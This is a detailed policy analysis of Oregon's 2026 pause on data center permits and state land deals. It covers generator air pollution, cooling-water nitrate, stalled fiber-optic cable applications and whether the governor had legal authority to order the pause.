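Routine testing is less worrying, since DEQ staff told Ehrlich that it does not release a concerning amount of pollution. Greenhouse gas figures offer a partial check on Jim Doherty's suspicion that Amazon runs its generators for far more than 12 hours a year. Facilities that emit more than 2,500 metric tons a year must report to DEQ's greenhouse gas program, and Loyd found that every Oregon data center was below that level in 2025. To reach it, a site would have to burn about 245,000 gallons of ordinary diesel, which the campus in the example would do in about 14 hours at full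 power.

Amazon's largest sites are therefore unlikely to have run all their generators at full power for much longer than the company says. But they could have run them for more hours at low power, and the emissions figures are presumably based on the companies' own fuel records. The records of operating hours and fuel use that permits require would be better evidence.

Outsiders cannot make the same calculations for Google's data centers in The Dalles because DEQ agreed to Google's request to keep its list of generators confidential as a trade secret.

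Generators could also run more if utilities asked data centers to use them when the grid is short of power. Most Oregon permits do not allow this. Federal rules would allow it for up to 50 hours a year. In the example, those hours would add 90 tons of nitrogen oxides, which together with emissions from testing would put the campus over the 100-ton threshold. The federal government can also override state limits. During storms in early 2026, the Department of Energy let data centers in 14 other states and the District of Columbia run on their own generators regardless of environmental restrictions.

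The pause does little to reduce these risks in the short term. It prevents companies from adding generators at new sites but leaves the existing ones in place, and those would cause the pollution if the basin lost power this winter.

### Optional pollution controls

Cleaner generators would directly reduce the risk from a blackout. Neither federal nor state rules require controls on emergency generators, because they seldom run. California, Virginia, Illinois and Washington have strictly limited the use of uncontrolled generators at data centers, according to Ehrlich.

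Operators can fit a diesel engine with selective catalytic reduction, which removes nitrogen oxides, and a filter that catches soot. They can also use an oxidation catalyst, which reduces carbon monoxide and organic compounds and is built into some filters. Ehrlich reports that a generator with controls emits about 90 percent less pollution and can cost more than $1 million, almost twice as much as a standard one. For a campus with 100 generators, the extra cost would approach $50 million.

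The benefit depends on how long a generator runs. The soot filter works immediately, but the catalytic system takes 15 to 20 minutes to warm up, according to Oregon DEQ. If the catalytic system removes no nitrogen oxides until then and 90 percent afterwards, it would cut them by only 30 to 45 percent in a half-hour test, 60 to 68 percent in a one-hour blackout, and close to 90 percent over ten hours. Controls are therefore most effective during long emergencies, which DEQ's permits regulate least.

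DEQ accounted for the warm-up time in the streamlined permit it offers data centers with these controls. To skip air quality modeling, a site must keep its nitrogen oxide emissions below 50 pounds an hour during scheduled testing. One 2.55-megawatt generator without controls emits about 36 pounds in an hour at full power. With controls, a site could run three to five half-hour tests each hour. The threshold does not apply to emergencies, when 100 uncontrolled generators would emit about 3,600 pounds an hour, 72 times the threshold.

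To qualify, a company has to install controls on every generator that powers its computer rooms, according to Oregon DEQ's *Your DEQ Online Submittal Guide*. Generators that serve only cooling, security or lighting do not need them.

DEQ began offering the permit in 2025 but had not issued one by the end of July 2026, although Loyd noted growing interest. Companies apparently did not think saving time on an application was worth the cost of the equipment. Amazon has since moved toward controls. It told Ehrlich that all generators at its new data centers would have them, but did not directly answer when she asked about replacing its existing generators. In February it applied to build a data center in Maryland with 92 large generators, all with catalytic reduction and soot filters, according to the Maryland Department of the Environment's *Notice of Air Quality Permit to Construct Application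 and Public Informational Meeting* (2026). Those generators total 253 megawatts, almost the same as the campus in the example, so controls are practical at that scale.

Accounts of Kotek's letter mention no exception for cleaner generators. A company that chooses the streamlined permit still has to wait until July, so the incentive is weaker for now. Replacing old generators at an existing data center may require a change to the site's permit, but if the company adds no capacity, the site is neither new nor expanding, so DEQ could reasonably approve the change during the pause.

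## Wastewater permits, groundwater pollution and water supply

Most data centers in Oregon buy drinking water from a city or port, evaporate much of it, and send the rest to a public treatment system rather than discharging it directly to a river or onto land. The pause can block some new discharges, but it can do little about the nitrate already in Eastern Oregon's wells, which comes mostly from farming.

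### How cooling uses up water

Very few Oregon data centers use their own groundwater, as Cochran, Hildebrand and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Centers and Water*, a study that four Oregon universities prepared for the advisory committee. The rest rely mostly on public systems. In cool weather, many can cool their servers with outside air alone. On hot days they also evaporate water to carry off heat, which works especially well in the dry air east of the Cascades.

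Amazon uses water for cooling only about 7 percent of the year, according to *AWS Water Use in Oregon*, the company's presentation to the committee (Schilz, 2026). Nearly all of that use is between June and August. Schilz, a water specialist at Amazon, said that using water cuts peak power demand by 25 to 35 percent on the hottest days.

Cooling water can circulate three to ten times, and in some systems up to 80 percent of the water a data center takes in evaporates. Salts, minerals and nitrate stay behind. Operators drain some of the concentrated water, called blowdown, and replace it with fresh water. Blowdown also contains chemicals that prevent corrosion, scale and microbial growth, and it can be warm enough to harm fish.

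### How evaporation concentrates nitrate

Nitrate is a form of nitrogen that crops need and that dissolves easily in water. The federal limit for nitrate in drinking water is 10 milligrams per liter (mg/L). Boardman's city water, which supplies Amazon's PDX90 data center, contained about 4.26 mg/L in July 2025, according to Kaleb Lay of Oregon Rural Action, interviewed in Hernandez (2026), *As new data centers are headed to Eastern Oregon*.

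Suppose a data center takes in a million gallons of that water and 80 percent evaporates. All the nitrate is now in 200,000 gallons:

4.26 mg/L × 1,000,000 ÷ 200,000 = 21.3 mg/L

The concentration is five times as high and more than twice the drinking water limit, but the nitrate still contains the same 36 pounds or so of nitrogen. The concentration would double if 50 percent of the water evaporated and rise tenfold if 90 percent did.

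The available measurements fit this arithmetic. Lay said water leaving PDX90 in August 2025 had about five times as much nitrate as the July supply, though he acknowledged it might not have been the same water. In Rolling Stone's *How Oregon's Data Center Boom is Supercharging a Water Crisis*, Cooper (2025) reported nitrate levels of up to 13 parts per million (practically the same as mg/L) in Amazon's cooling water and up to 56 in the water that came out, a ratio of 4.3. According to TheBlaze's *Google data center gobbled up nearly 300 million gallons*, Google withdrew 358.3 million gallons in The Dalles in 2021 and discharged 83.8 million. Those volumes imply the same ratio.

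### Which permit covers the wastewater

A company that discharges its own cooling water has four permit options, according to Kucinski. Which one applies depends on where the water goes and how much there is.

| Destination | Gallons a day | Permit |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Up to 25,000 | WPCF general permit 2501 |
| Land | More than 25,000 | WPCF individual permit |
| River or other surface water | Up to 500,000 | NPDES general permit 100-J |
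| River or other surface water | More than 500,000 | NPDES individual permit |

A general permit sets standard conditions for many similar facilities, while DEQ writes an individual permit for one site. It is unclear whether the pause stops a company from registering under an existing general permit.

A large campus could easily exceed the general land permit's limit of 25,000 gallons a day. Schilz estimated that a fully developed Amazon campus would use about 22 million gallons of water a year. If it used all of that in three summer months and 80 percent evaporated, it would discharge about 48,000 gallons a day. To stay under the limit, it would have to store water in a pond and release it over a longer period.

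Amazon already has a land permit in Hermiston. DEQ fined the company $10,400 for starting a wastewater pond there without approval and for running an emergency engine for more than 50 hours in a year outside emergencies, according to Elkhorn Media Group's *DEQ fines Amazon Web Services*.

More often, the water goes into a public sewer. Kucinski listed six cities with data centers on their sewer systems: Portland, The Dalles, Hillsboro, Hermiston, Boardman and Umatilla. The city gives the data center permission to connect, and DEQ regulates what leaves the city's treatment plant. The city must check that its plant can handle the volume and heat. Water that is too clean or too alkaline can also disrupt the bacteria that small plants use to remove pollutants, and recovery can take weeks.

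Kotek's letter names city and county permits separately because the city holds the DEQ permit in these cases. The instruction should also cover some newer arrangements, in which a data center may own the land and the treatment system while the city becomes the permit holder. Kucinski described these arrangements to the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee at its March session, according to the committee's summary, *Data Centers and Water Issues* (2026).

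DEQ often lacks basic information about the water that data centers use and discharge. Kucinski said that some companies were reluctant to disclose where their water came from, how many times they recirculated it or what they added to it, which slowed or stalled their permits. He knew of no universal requirement to test what data centers discharge. When a data center's wastewater enters a city sewer, the city's reports to DEQ usually combine it with everyone else's. Secrecy agreements can restrict access further. In 2017, Amazon refused to give Hermiston wastewater data unless the city signed one, according to OPB.

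### Nitrate in the Lower Umatilla Basin

The Lower Umatilla Basin, in northern Morrow and Umatilla counties, had a nitrate problem long before it had data centers. DEQ declared 352,000 acres a groundwater management area in 1990. Amazon opened its first large data center in Morrow County in 2011.

Many rural households in northeast Oregon drink from private wells. Since 2024, the Oregon Health Authority has found unsafe nitrate levels in at least 634 of these wells, some with nearly ten times the federal limit, according to *Amazon to pay $20.5 million settlement over northeast Oregon nitrate pollution* (Baumhardt, 2026). High nitrate levels can prevent infants' blood from carrying enough oxygen, and long-term exposure is linked to cancer and thyroid disease.

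Nitrate contamination is still getting slightly worse. Oregon DEQ's *Groundwater Nitrate Trend Analysis* (2025) covers 33 wells over 32 years. Recent nitrate levels exceeded 10 mg/L in about 40 percent of the wells, compared with about 32 percent based on long-term averages. The wells do not cover the whole management area, so these percentages may not apply throughout it, but DEQ concluded that nitrate was probably still leaching into the groundwater.

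The main estimate of where the nitrate comes from is 15 years old. In *Estimation of Nitrogen Sources, Nitrogen Applied, And Nitrogen Leached to Groundwater*, DEQ's Richerson (2011) multiplied the nitrogen each source put on the land by the share he expected to leach. He estimated that irrigated farming accounted for 81.6 percent of the nitrogen reaching groundwater, pastures for 8.1 percent, food processors' wastewater for 4.6 percent and septic systems for 3.9 percent.

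Oregon DEQ's *Nitrate Contamination*, a current web page, has different figures from the same 2011 analysis: about 70 percent from irrigated farmland, 13 percent from large dairies and cattle farms, 8 percent from pastures, 5 percent from food processing, and 5 percent from septic systems and other sources. The difference probably reflects how DEQ classifies manure. Richerson counted manure spread on irrigated crops as irrigated farming.

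He assumed leaching rates of 10 percent for irrigated farms and 5 percent for fields that receive food processors' wastewater. He used the lower rate for those fields because DEQ permits limit how much nitrogen goes on them. He thought both rates were probably too low. Later violations also suggest that the rate for food processors was optimistic. Lamb Weston, a potato processor, exceeded its limits by about 446,990 pounds of nitrogen between 2015 and 2021, according to Whole Community News' *Lower Umatilla groundwater gets more nitrate contamination*.

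The Port of Morrow has also repeatedly broken its limits. The port collects wastewater from food processors, storage facilities and data centers near Boardman and sends it to farms as irrigation water. By January 2025, the state had fined the port at least $3.1 million, according to OPB's *Oregon port temporarily allowed to apply wastewater to fields* (2025). DEQ fined it again that September, according to Figueroa's *Oregon DEQ again fines Port of Morrow for wastewater violations* (2025).

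For years the port spread wastewater even in winter, when few crops are growing to take up the nitrogen. DEQ changed the port's permit in 2022 to stop this (OPB, *Port of Morrow to spend $200 million for water quality improvements*, 2022), but in January 2025 the port received temporary permission to resume. That October, it pledged to end the practice. The port has estimated its share of the basin's nitrate at about 3.5 percent. Given the violations, the true share for processors and the port could be higher, but it would have to be many times higher to rival irrigated farming's.

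### What the data centers contribute

None of these estimates has a category for data centers. Critics argue that data centers worsen the pollution by concentrating nitrate in the water before it goes back onto fields. They also say the extra wastewater flushes nitrogen through the sandy soil. Greg Pettit, who worked at DEQ for 38 years, told Cooper that "the more water you put on, the faster you're going to drive the nitrogen" down.

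Amazon denies contributing to the contamination. It told Cooper that it does not add nitrate and that its facilities use and return too little water to have "any meaningful impact on water quality."

Amazon's argument is strong at the scale of the whole basin. The company used 136 million gallons from the Port of Morrow in 2024, according to Schilz. Even if all of that water had contained 13 mg/L of nitrate, the highest level Cooper reported going in, it would have carried about 15,000 pounds of nitrogen. Richerson estimated that irrigated farms brought in 14.5 million pounds a year, nearly a thousand times as much. Lamb Weston's excess alone averaged about 64,000 pounds a year. Any nitrogen in the groundwater Amazon used was already in the basin.

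The amount of extra water also looks small. If Amazon had returned water at the ratio in Google's figures, it would have sent about 32 million gallons back to the port, 1 percent of the 3.2 billion gallons the port supplied that year. Most of it would have arrived in summer, when crops can use it, although the port stores wastewater in lagoons and may spread it later.

These totals do not rule out harm to wells near particular fields. A household's risk depends on how much nitrogen and water the port puts on the land nearby, and testing that would require measuring the wastewater, the fields and the wells. Amazon could also return more water as it expands.

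In March 2026, Amazon agreed to pay $20.5 million to settle its part of a lawsuit by Morrow County residents over nitrate pollution. Amazon did not admit fault and said it wanted to avoid a long legal fight, so the payment is weak evidence that it caused the pollution. The residents' lawyers said they would continue the case against the port and other companies, including Lamb Weston.

Nitrate levels in the wastewater may fall before the pause ends. Schilz said the port would switch its supply to river water in 2027, through two treatment plants that Amazon is paying for. The switch will lower the nitrate in the wastewater if the river contains less than the wells.

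### How much water the data centers use

Google's data centers in The Dalles use far more water than any other Oregon site whose water use is public. Their use rose from 104 million gallons in 2012 to 434 million in 2024 (OPB, 2026) and nearly 550 million in 2025 (OregonLive, *More Oregon water for Google’s data centers, more concern over secrecy*, 2026). Cochran and colleagues give 361 million for 2024, apparently because they count the water that evaporated rather than all the water Google took in.

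Hillsboro has many more data centers, but they use little of the city's water. They used about 111 million gallons in 2025, according to the Hillsboro Water Department (2026). Meta's Prineville campus, which is cooled mainly with outside air, used 70 million gallons in 2024.

| Site | Million gallons | Year | Share of local supply or use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, The Dalles | Nearly 550 | 2025 | Nearly 40% | OregonLive |
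| Amazon, Port of Morrow | 136 | 2024 | 4% | Schilz |
| All data centers, Hillsboro | 111 | 2025 | 1.76% | Hillsboro Water Department |
| Meta, Prineville | 70 | 2024 | Not given | Cochran and colleagues |
| Amazon, City of Umatilla | 59 | 2024 | 11% | Schilz |
| Amazon, Hermiston area | 48 | 2024 | 3% | Schilz |

None of these comes close to the 5 million gallons a day that Senator Wyden's office cited for large data centers. Google's sites in The Dalles together averaged about 1.5 million in 2025. But annual averages understate summer demand. Amazon used 284 million gallons across Oregon in 2024, which is less than 800,000 gallons a day over the full year but would be about 3 million a day if it all fell between June and August.

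Forecasts of water use at new campuses vary widely. Columbia Riverkeeper (2026), an environmental group, estimates that a 100-megawatt data center consumes 100 million gallons a year. Amazon told the advisory committee that a campus of that size would use about 9 million.

Both figures can be checked against water usage effectiveness, the liters of water a site consumes for each kilowatt-hour of computing. Schilz gave a North American average of 0.54. At that rate, 100 megawatts of computing running all year would need about 125 million gallons, so Columbia Riverkeeper's estimate is reasonable for a typical data center. Amazon's Oregon average in 2024 was 0.16, or about 37 million gallons for the same computing. Its figure of 9 million would therefore hold only if its latest design needs about a quarter as much water per kilowatt-hour as its existing Oregon sites, or if the campus runs well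 below full power.

Lay said the campus that Amazon is planning near Boardman would use a gigawatt of electricity. It would need 90 million gallons of water a year by Amazon's estimate for new campuses, about 370 million at Amazon's 2024 average, and a billion by Columbia Riverkeeper's estimate.

### Amazon's comparison with farming

According to Sierra, an Amazon manager told legislators in September that one of the company's data centers used less water than the local agriculture industry. The claim is true but not very informative, because it compares one facility with an entire industry.

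Schilz said that a fully developed campus used less than 23 percent as much water as a 125-acre crop circle, a field watered by a rotating sprinkler, or pivot. He assumed that the crop consumed 2.25 feet of water a year. That comes to about 281 acre-feet, or 92 million gallons, so the campus's 22 million gallons is closer to 24 percent. Amazon's total use in Oregon equals that of about three crop circles. The advisory committee's summary could mislead readers because it applies the "quarter of an irrigation pivot" figure, which is for one campus, to Amazon's use in general.

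Irrigation accounts for 78 percent of Oregon's annual water use, while all public supply, including most data centers, accounts for 9 percent. But data centers mostly use treated drinking water, and their demand peaks in summer, when cities have the least to spare. Comparing data centers with farms therefore doesn't show whether a city has enough water or treatment capacity.

The Dalles is the clearest case of data center demand on a city's water supply. A 2024 city plan allows for at least a million more gallons a day for an unnamed industrial user, about as much as Google was already using, according to OPB's *As Google's water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (2026). The city wants to enlarge its reservoir. Mayor Richard Mays said Google was "not a factor" and that the city would have pursued the expansion anyway. That may well be true, but Google's growing use still takes up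 capacity that residents and other businesses might need.

Amazon's comparison also leaves out the water that power plants consume and reservoirs lose to evaporation. Cochran and colleagues estimated this water use at 19 billion gallons for Meta's Prineville campus in 2024, more than 250 times its direct use. The figure is highly uncertain. The regional average they cite elsewhere in the study, 2.51 gallons per kilowatt-hour, would give about 4.3 billion. By either method, a data center's electricity can account for far more water than its cooling.

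### What pausing permits can change

The pause can stop new discharges that need a new company permit or a change to a city's permit. But if a city's wastewater plant has room under its existing permit, a new data center may be able to connect without a new DEQ wastewater permit. The pause would then delay the data center only through its air permit.

Existing discharges can continue even if DEQ delays a renewal. When the Port of Morrow's permit expired in 2006, DEQ told the port to continue until the agency could write a new one, according to InvestigateWest's *Water contamination worsened as DEQ went easy on Port of Morrow*.

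The pause might also delay a project that could reduce demand for fresh water. In March, Hermiston was working with DEQ on a system to reuse some discharged water, possibly in irrigation canals. If the city needs a permit change for data center water, DEQ might have to put the project on hold.

Water rights are outside the pause because the Oregon Water Resources Department, not DEQ, handles them. New summer rights to river water are generally unavailable, especially in Eastern Oregon, but cities can take decades to use all the water their old rights allow, while most other users have five to seven years. A city can therefore supply a growing data center without a new water right, which may leave less water for farmers with newer rights or for rivers where the state protects water for fish.

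The pause also does not apply to fertilizer on farmland, where the largest reduction in nitrate is possible. Richerson calculated that a 5 percent cut in leaching from irrigated farms would offset about 90 percent of the nitrate from food processors' wastewater.

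## The earlier pause on state land and the fiber-optic projects it caught

Before Kotek paused pollution permits for data centers, she cancelled one sale of state land in July and paused similar transactions across Oregon in September. Neither step appears to have stopped a data center, but the September pause held up at least 20 applications to bury fiber-optic cable along highways.

### The Salem land sale

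Verrus, a California company, began talks about a data center in Salem in March 2025 and signed a non-disclosure agreement with SEDCOR, the city's economic development agency, according to Salem Reporter's *Salem discloses proposed Mill Creek data center project*. The city did not reveal the plan until July 2026. The project would cost $5 billion. Verrus originally planned to build on 75 acres, about 32 of them state land at the Mill Creek Corporate Center in southeast Salem.

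On July 30, days after angry residents confronted the city council, Kotek directed the Department of Administrative Services to terminate the state's contract to sell the land. She acted "upon learning of the proposed development," the Oregon Governor's Office said in *Governor Kotek Directs State to Withdraw Land for Proposed Salem Data Center*. *Oregon governor puts the kibosh on plans for Salem data center* (Webster, 2026) reported that Verrus was early in the contract phase. That probably made it easier for the state to withdraw. The following week, Kotek said she had ended the use of state land because "we need to have more conversations about how to do this better," according to the Oregon Governor's Office.

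It was unclear that day whether Kotek could stop the project or had even fully cancelled the land sale, according to *Oregon Gov. Kotek stops state from selling land for Salem data center* (Dake, 2026). Verrus did not need the state's land to start. On July 31, it applied to the city to build two one-story buildings, with a combined footprint of 600,000 square feet, on three privately owned lots covering 100.2 acres, according to *Verrus data center filing sidesteps land-sale block and looming moratorium* (w.media, 2026). Verrus valued the project at $394 million in the application, far less than $5 billion, probably because the lower figure leaves out later phases and the servers.

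Verrus also faced a possible city moratorium. Salem's council was due to discuss one the following Monday, and by August 11 it had voted unanimously to begin adopting one. Filing early may protect the company, but w.media noted that this could depend on whether the city considered the application complete.

Verrus's chief executive, Nelson Abramson, said in August that the company was going ahead. In an interview published in *Proposed data center in Salem stalled* (Frost, 2026), he described the application as the first phase and said he hoped to "find a path forward" with Kotek's office on the state land. Kotek's September direction blocked that effort until July 2027, unless she or the Legislature lifts the restriction sooner.

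The permit pause might not stop Verrus either. According to Frost, the company's design uses batteries for backup power, while many Oregon data centers use diesel generators. If the Salem campus has no large generators, it may not need the air permit that blocks most other large projects. The campus might also have little effect on Salem's wastewater permit. It is projected to use 39 million gallons of water a year, but Abramson said it would mainly use air cooling and add a fine spray of water on the hottest days, so much of the water should evaporate before reaching a sewer. Verrus might still need DEQ's stormwater permit for construction, and it is unclear whether Kotek meant to pause those permits. The project that prompted her first intervention could therefore be one of the few large data centers that can go ahead during both pauses.

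### What Kotek told the agencies on September 8

The state-land pause applies the Salem decision to every state agency. For data center projects, agencies may not approve any pending sale, transfer, lease or rental of state property, or any easement, right-of-way or land-use permit. Like the permit pause, this one is due to end on July 1, 2027. Agencies do not have to undo approvals they have already given.

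The pause can indirectly affect data centers on private land, because they may need state permission to run power lines, cables or pipes across public land. An easement lets someone use another owner's land for a particular purpose, such as a power line. Companies also bury cables and pipes in highway rights-of-way, the strips of public land that contain roads and their shoulders.

At a rally that day, Kotek presented the pause as the most she could do alone. "This is what I can do right now under Oregon law," she said, according to KLCC's *Gov. Tina Kotek says she now supports a data center moratorium* (2026). Her office could not yet say how many projects the pause would affect and was waiting for status reports due from agencies by September 14.

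Some news reports, including one by Sierra in September, call the direction an executive order. OPB's *Fiber, broadband projects by Oregon highways on hold* (2026) and The Corvallis Advocate's *After Kotek Data Center Moratorium, ODOT Puts a Hold on Broadband* (2026) are versions of the same October story from the Oregon Capital Chronicle, but the first uses "executive order" and the second uses "directive." "Directive" is safer because the instructions reached agency heads in a letter from Kotek's chief of staff, Emerald Bogue. That letter is the source to request for the exact terms.

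The exact terms matter because Kotek and her staff described the scope in at least three ways:

- The press release covered requests for state property "for data center projects."
- At the rally, Kotek said agencies would stop work on any state land transaction "connected to a new data center," according to States Newsroom's *Gov. Kotek pauses data centers on state land* (2026).
- Bogue's letter referred to "data center-related easements" and to possible sales or transfers of state property, according to Willamette Week.

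All three descriptions cover a company that wants to lease state land for a data center. They differ on whether they cover a cable that runs past several data centers and also carries other traffic. Such a cable is "related" to data centers but not obviously "for" a data center project, and if it serves only existing data centers, it is not connected to a "new" one.

Bogue seems to have expected doubtful cases. She told agency heads that their status reports must include "any uncertainty" about how their work related to data centers. That would help the governor's office find these cases, but it did not give agencies a test for deciding them.

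### Twenty applications to bury cable

The Oregon Department of Transportation (ODOT) had to make such a decision about fiber-optic cables, which carry internet data and usually run underground beside state highways. Companies need ODOT's permission to install them there. After Kotek's direction, ODOT paused at least 20 applications from three companies, according to records it released to the Oregon Capital Chronicle.

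| Company | Applications on hold | Where the cables would go | Connection to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zayo | 9 | From Morrow to Multnomah counties, and between Wheeler and Clackamas counties | In 2025 it finished a 622-mile route linking data centers in Umatilla and Prineville to Reno, Nevada |
| Lumen | 9 | Wasco, Umatilla, Baker, Lincoln, Linn and Malheur counties | It owns six data centers in Oregon |
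| Intermountain Infrastructure Group | 2 | Umatilla County | It owns no data centers in Oregon but is building a fiber corridor across the Pacific Northwest |

These applications were for cables, not data centers, but the companies wanted to bury a large amount of conduit, the pipe that holds the cables. That "strongly indicated a potential connection to data centers," ODOT spokesperson Kevin Glenn told the Capital Chronicle. He said the agency had limited insight into the full purpose of the work, so it asked the companies to describe the projects. ODOT gave them no deadline to reply.

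ODOT's caution is understandable. It risked defying the governor if it approved a cable that turned out to serve a new data center, whereas holding back an unrelated cable would mainly hurt the company and its customers. Bogue had also told agencies to stop work on pending requests immediately, which left little time to investigate first.

But the amount of conduit is weak evidence of what a cable is for. All three companies' networks also connect cellular providers and other large users of data. Zayo's route from Morrow County to Multnomah County would link the Boardman area with Portland, so data centers would probably be important customers. Those customers could easily be existing data centers, though, and Kotek's stated aim was to stop new ones.

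The companies' answers may not settle the matter. Glenn said officials were checking whether the projects were "specific to data centers." A company that sells capacity to many kinds of customers could truthfully answer no about almost any long-distance cable, and ODOT would then release most of the applications. If ODOT asked instead whether any data center would use the cable, the truthful answer would often be yes, and most of the applications would stay on hold. ODOT could ask to see customer contracts, but the companies may be unwilling to share them or may not have signed up customers yet.

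The delay could also affect people who have nothing to do with data centers. Long-distance cables do not usually run to individual homes, but local internet providers can buy capacity on them. The Capital Chronicle's story gives the routes of the 20 projects but not their customers, so it does not show how much rural internet service depends on them. D'Attaray (2026), in *Oregon Governor’s New Order Pauses Fiber Broadband Projects*, presented the holds as a broadband problem.

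### The industry's objection

The Data Center Coalition, which represents tech companies, objected that the holds burdened companies that had otherwise followed the state's rules. Khara Boender, the coalition's West Coast director of government affairs, said "pausing agency work midstream" put jobs, tax revenue and community benefits at risk and would worry companies considering long-term investments in Oregon.

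Her complaint about process is the stronger part. ODOT stopped the applications because of who might use the cables, a question the companies may not have expected when they applied. It did not say that any application broke its rules for using highway land. The lack of a deadline adds to the uncertainty. Glenn said the timing depended on the companies, but he did not say how soon ODOT would decide after they replied. An application could stay on hold until July 2027 if a company does not reply or its answer does not satisfy ODOT.

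Boender's prediction about investment is harder to judge because she did not name a company that had changed its plans, and the three cable companies did not respond to the Capital Chronicle's requests for comment over two weeks. Intermountain has the most obvious scheduling problem, because it was due to complete its corridor this year.

ODOT does not appear to have released any of the applications since. On November 2, D'Attaray said all 20 were still paused, and news outlets do not seem to have reported a later release.

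### No data centers on state land

The 20 holds at ODOT are consistent with the later statement from the governor's office that no state agency was considering a data center on state property, because the held applications were for cables that might serve data centers, not for the data centers themselves.

These facts suggest that the state-land pause was badly matched to its purpose. If it covered only data centers on state property, it could stop only possible future requests. ODOT read it more broadly, so it immediately affected companies that were not asking to build data centers. The Morrow County planner expected that no planned data center there involved state land, which could be true of the building sites but not of the cables that would connect them.

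A broad reading of the pause can be justified because data centers need fast connections, and a state that wants to slow their growth could reasonably refuse to let companies run those connections along its highways. But the reason Kotek gave in September was that Oregon needed to understand how data centers affect its water, energy, infrastructure and natural resources before it let companies build more of them on public land. A buried cable uses little water or electricity itself, so holding it back protects those resources only if doing so prevents or delays a new data center. ODOT did not yet know whether holding back any of the 20 projects would do that.

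### Defining a data center project

A government that wants to copy the state-land pause has to define both a data center and the kind of connection to one that makes a project subject to the pause. On the day of Kotek's direction, consultants told Oregon lawmakers that the lack of a clear definition made data centers hard to count, according to States Newsroom. Even with a perfect definition, ODOT would not have known what to do with a shared cable. New York's 50-megawatt threshold would not help with shared cables either, because it is based on a facility's power demand.

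One workable rule would stop a cable, pipe or power line only if the applicant is building it mainly to serve a new or expanding data center. The applicant could name its intended customers in a signed statement, and the agency could reject the application or revoke the permit if the statement was false. The order could also require the agency to resume normal processing if it has not found a connection to a data center within a set time, perhaps 30 days after it receives the statement.

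This rule would leave a loophole. A data center developer could have a telecommunications company build the cable, and that company could list enough other customers to qualify. Covering every cable a data center might use would close the loophole, but it would also stop much ordinary internet construction. The narrower rule is probably better for a temporary pause, since a cable alone does not let anyone build a data center.

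DEQ has less need to guess under the permit pause, which OPB described as an expansion of the state-land pause, than ODOT did. Air permit applicants have to tell DEQ about the site and its generators, so the agency can usually identify data centers. DEQ's position is more like ODOT's with city wastewater permits, because data centers share the treatment plants with other users.

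## Whether the governor may order the pause, and how a court would decide

Oregon law puts DEQ under the Environmental Quality Commission, through which the governor has formal control over the agency. The main permit statutes do not list waiting for a new law as a ground for refusing a permit, but they also set no deadline for issuing one to a data center. The City of Umatilla and Umatilla County therefore have a good argument that Kotek lacked the power to order the pause, but they may find it harder to win a court order that ends the delay on a particular permit. As of early December 2026, news outlets had not reported a state response, a hearing or a ruling in their case.

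### Who can direct DEQ

Chapter 468 of the Oregon Revised Statutes (ORS), published as the Oregon Legislature's *Environmental Quality Generally* (2023), sets out the chain of command. The governor appoints the commission's five members to four-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and may remove them. The commission sets DEQ's policies, adopts its rules and appoints its director, who serves "at the pleasure of the commission." The director runs the department "subject to policy direction by" the commission. None of these sections gives the governor power to instruct the director.

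The governor herself appoints the heads of some other Oregon agencies, including the departments of Agriculture, Energy and Administrative Services, according to the State of Oregon's *Agency Head and Board and Commission Requirements*, a list from October 2025. At ODOT, which held back the fiber-optic cables, a commission appoints the director but has to consult the governor first. DEQ's commission does not have to consult her. The Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 998* (2025), proposed by a state senator, would have let the governor appoint and dismiss DEQ's director. The October 2025 list still shows the commission appointing Feldon, so the bill apparently did not become law.

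In practice, Kotek has more influence than the statutes give her, because all five commissioners owe their current terms to her. She appointed Matt Donegan and Karen Moynahan in 2024, according to Porter's *Legislative Review of Executive Appointments* (2024), a legislative analyst's memo. She also appointed Silvia Tanner and reappointed Mark Webb, according to Porter's 2025 memo. Ann Gravatt's term began in February 2026, according to a later legislative memo. If Feldon had ignored the letter, Kotek could have asked the commissioners to dismiss her and removed any who refused. That gave Feldon a strong reason to comply, but it does not make the letter legally binding on her.

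The state's lawyers could instead rely on the Oregon Constitution, which gives the governor the chief executive power and the duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. ORS 468.030 places DEQ in the executive branch, so they could argue that the governor may tell it, like any executive agency, how to use the discretion it already has. But faithfully executing a permit law normally means processing permits, which weakens the argument.

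The commission could adopt the pause itself. That would answer the objection that the wrong official gave the order, but opponents could still argue that the permit statutes do not allow a pause, whoever orders it. No news report mentions a commission vote on the pause. An ordinary rule would need a public hearing first. Oregon's administrative procedures law also allows temporary rules without a hearing if waiting would cause serious harm, but they expire after 180 days at most. A temporary rule that took effect in early January could last until about July 1.

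### What DEQ owes an applicant

ORS 468.065, the general permit statute, lets DEQ set the form of an application and ask for plans and other information. It sets no deadline for DEQ's decision. ORS 468.070 lets DEQ refuse a permit for a false statement in the application, a breach of permit conditions, or a violation of environmental statutes or of the commission's rules, standards or orders. If DEQ refuses, the applicant can demand a contested case, a formal hearing much like a trial.

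DEQ has not refused Amazon's permit for Boardman, so Amazon has no findings to rebut and no refusal to challenge at a hearing. In that respect, a paused applicant is worse off than a rejected one. DEQ would reply that the statute restricts refusals, not the timing of decisions.

The commission's rules are stricter about timing. Under Oregon Administrative Rules' *Issuance or Denial of a Permit*, DEQ "will take action upon the matter as expeditiously as possible" after public comment on an air permit, and it must give reasons if it denies the permit. For discharges to rivers and other surface water, the rules' *Issuance of NPDES Permits* requires DEQ to review each complete application "on its own merits." The director must then make a final decision "as soon as practicable" after public comment.

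These phrases allow delay when an application is difficult or the agency is short of staff. They do not easily cover a finished application that DEQ holds back because the governor wants time to consider new policy.

The timing of the pause weakens most applicants' claims. The air rule requires DEQ to act quickly only after the comment period. Under the pause, DEQ stops work when a draft reaches the comment stage, so for most applications the duty has not begun. The Boardman application is probably an exception, because DEQ opened comment on it a month before Kotek's letter. Applicants may also be further from a decision than they think, because DEQ does not consider an air permit application complete until it has approved the final assessment of health risks from toxic pollutants, which can take more than a year.

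Oregon lawmakers have set firm deadlines for some other environmental approvals. DEQ has 60 days to decide on a solid waste site, under *Issuance of permits* in the Oregon Revised Statutes. It has 30 days to act on air and water permits for drilling a geothermal well, under *ORS 468A.080*. *Oregon Revised Statutes* also sets a 60-day limit for notices that a company plans to build a new source of air pollution.

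| Application | Deadline | If the state misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Solid waste disposal site | 60 days | The application counts as approved unless the commission extends the deadline |
| Air and water permits for drilling a geothermal well | 30 days | No automatic approval |
| Notice of a new source of air pollution | 60 days | Construction may proceed unless federal law prohibits it |
| Air permit for a new data center | No set number of days | No automatic approval |

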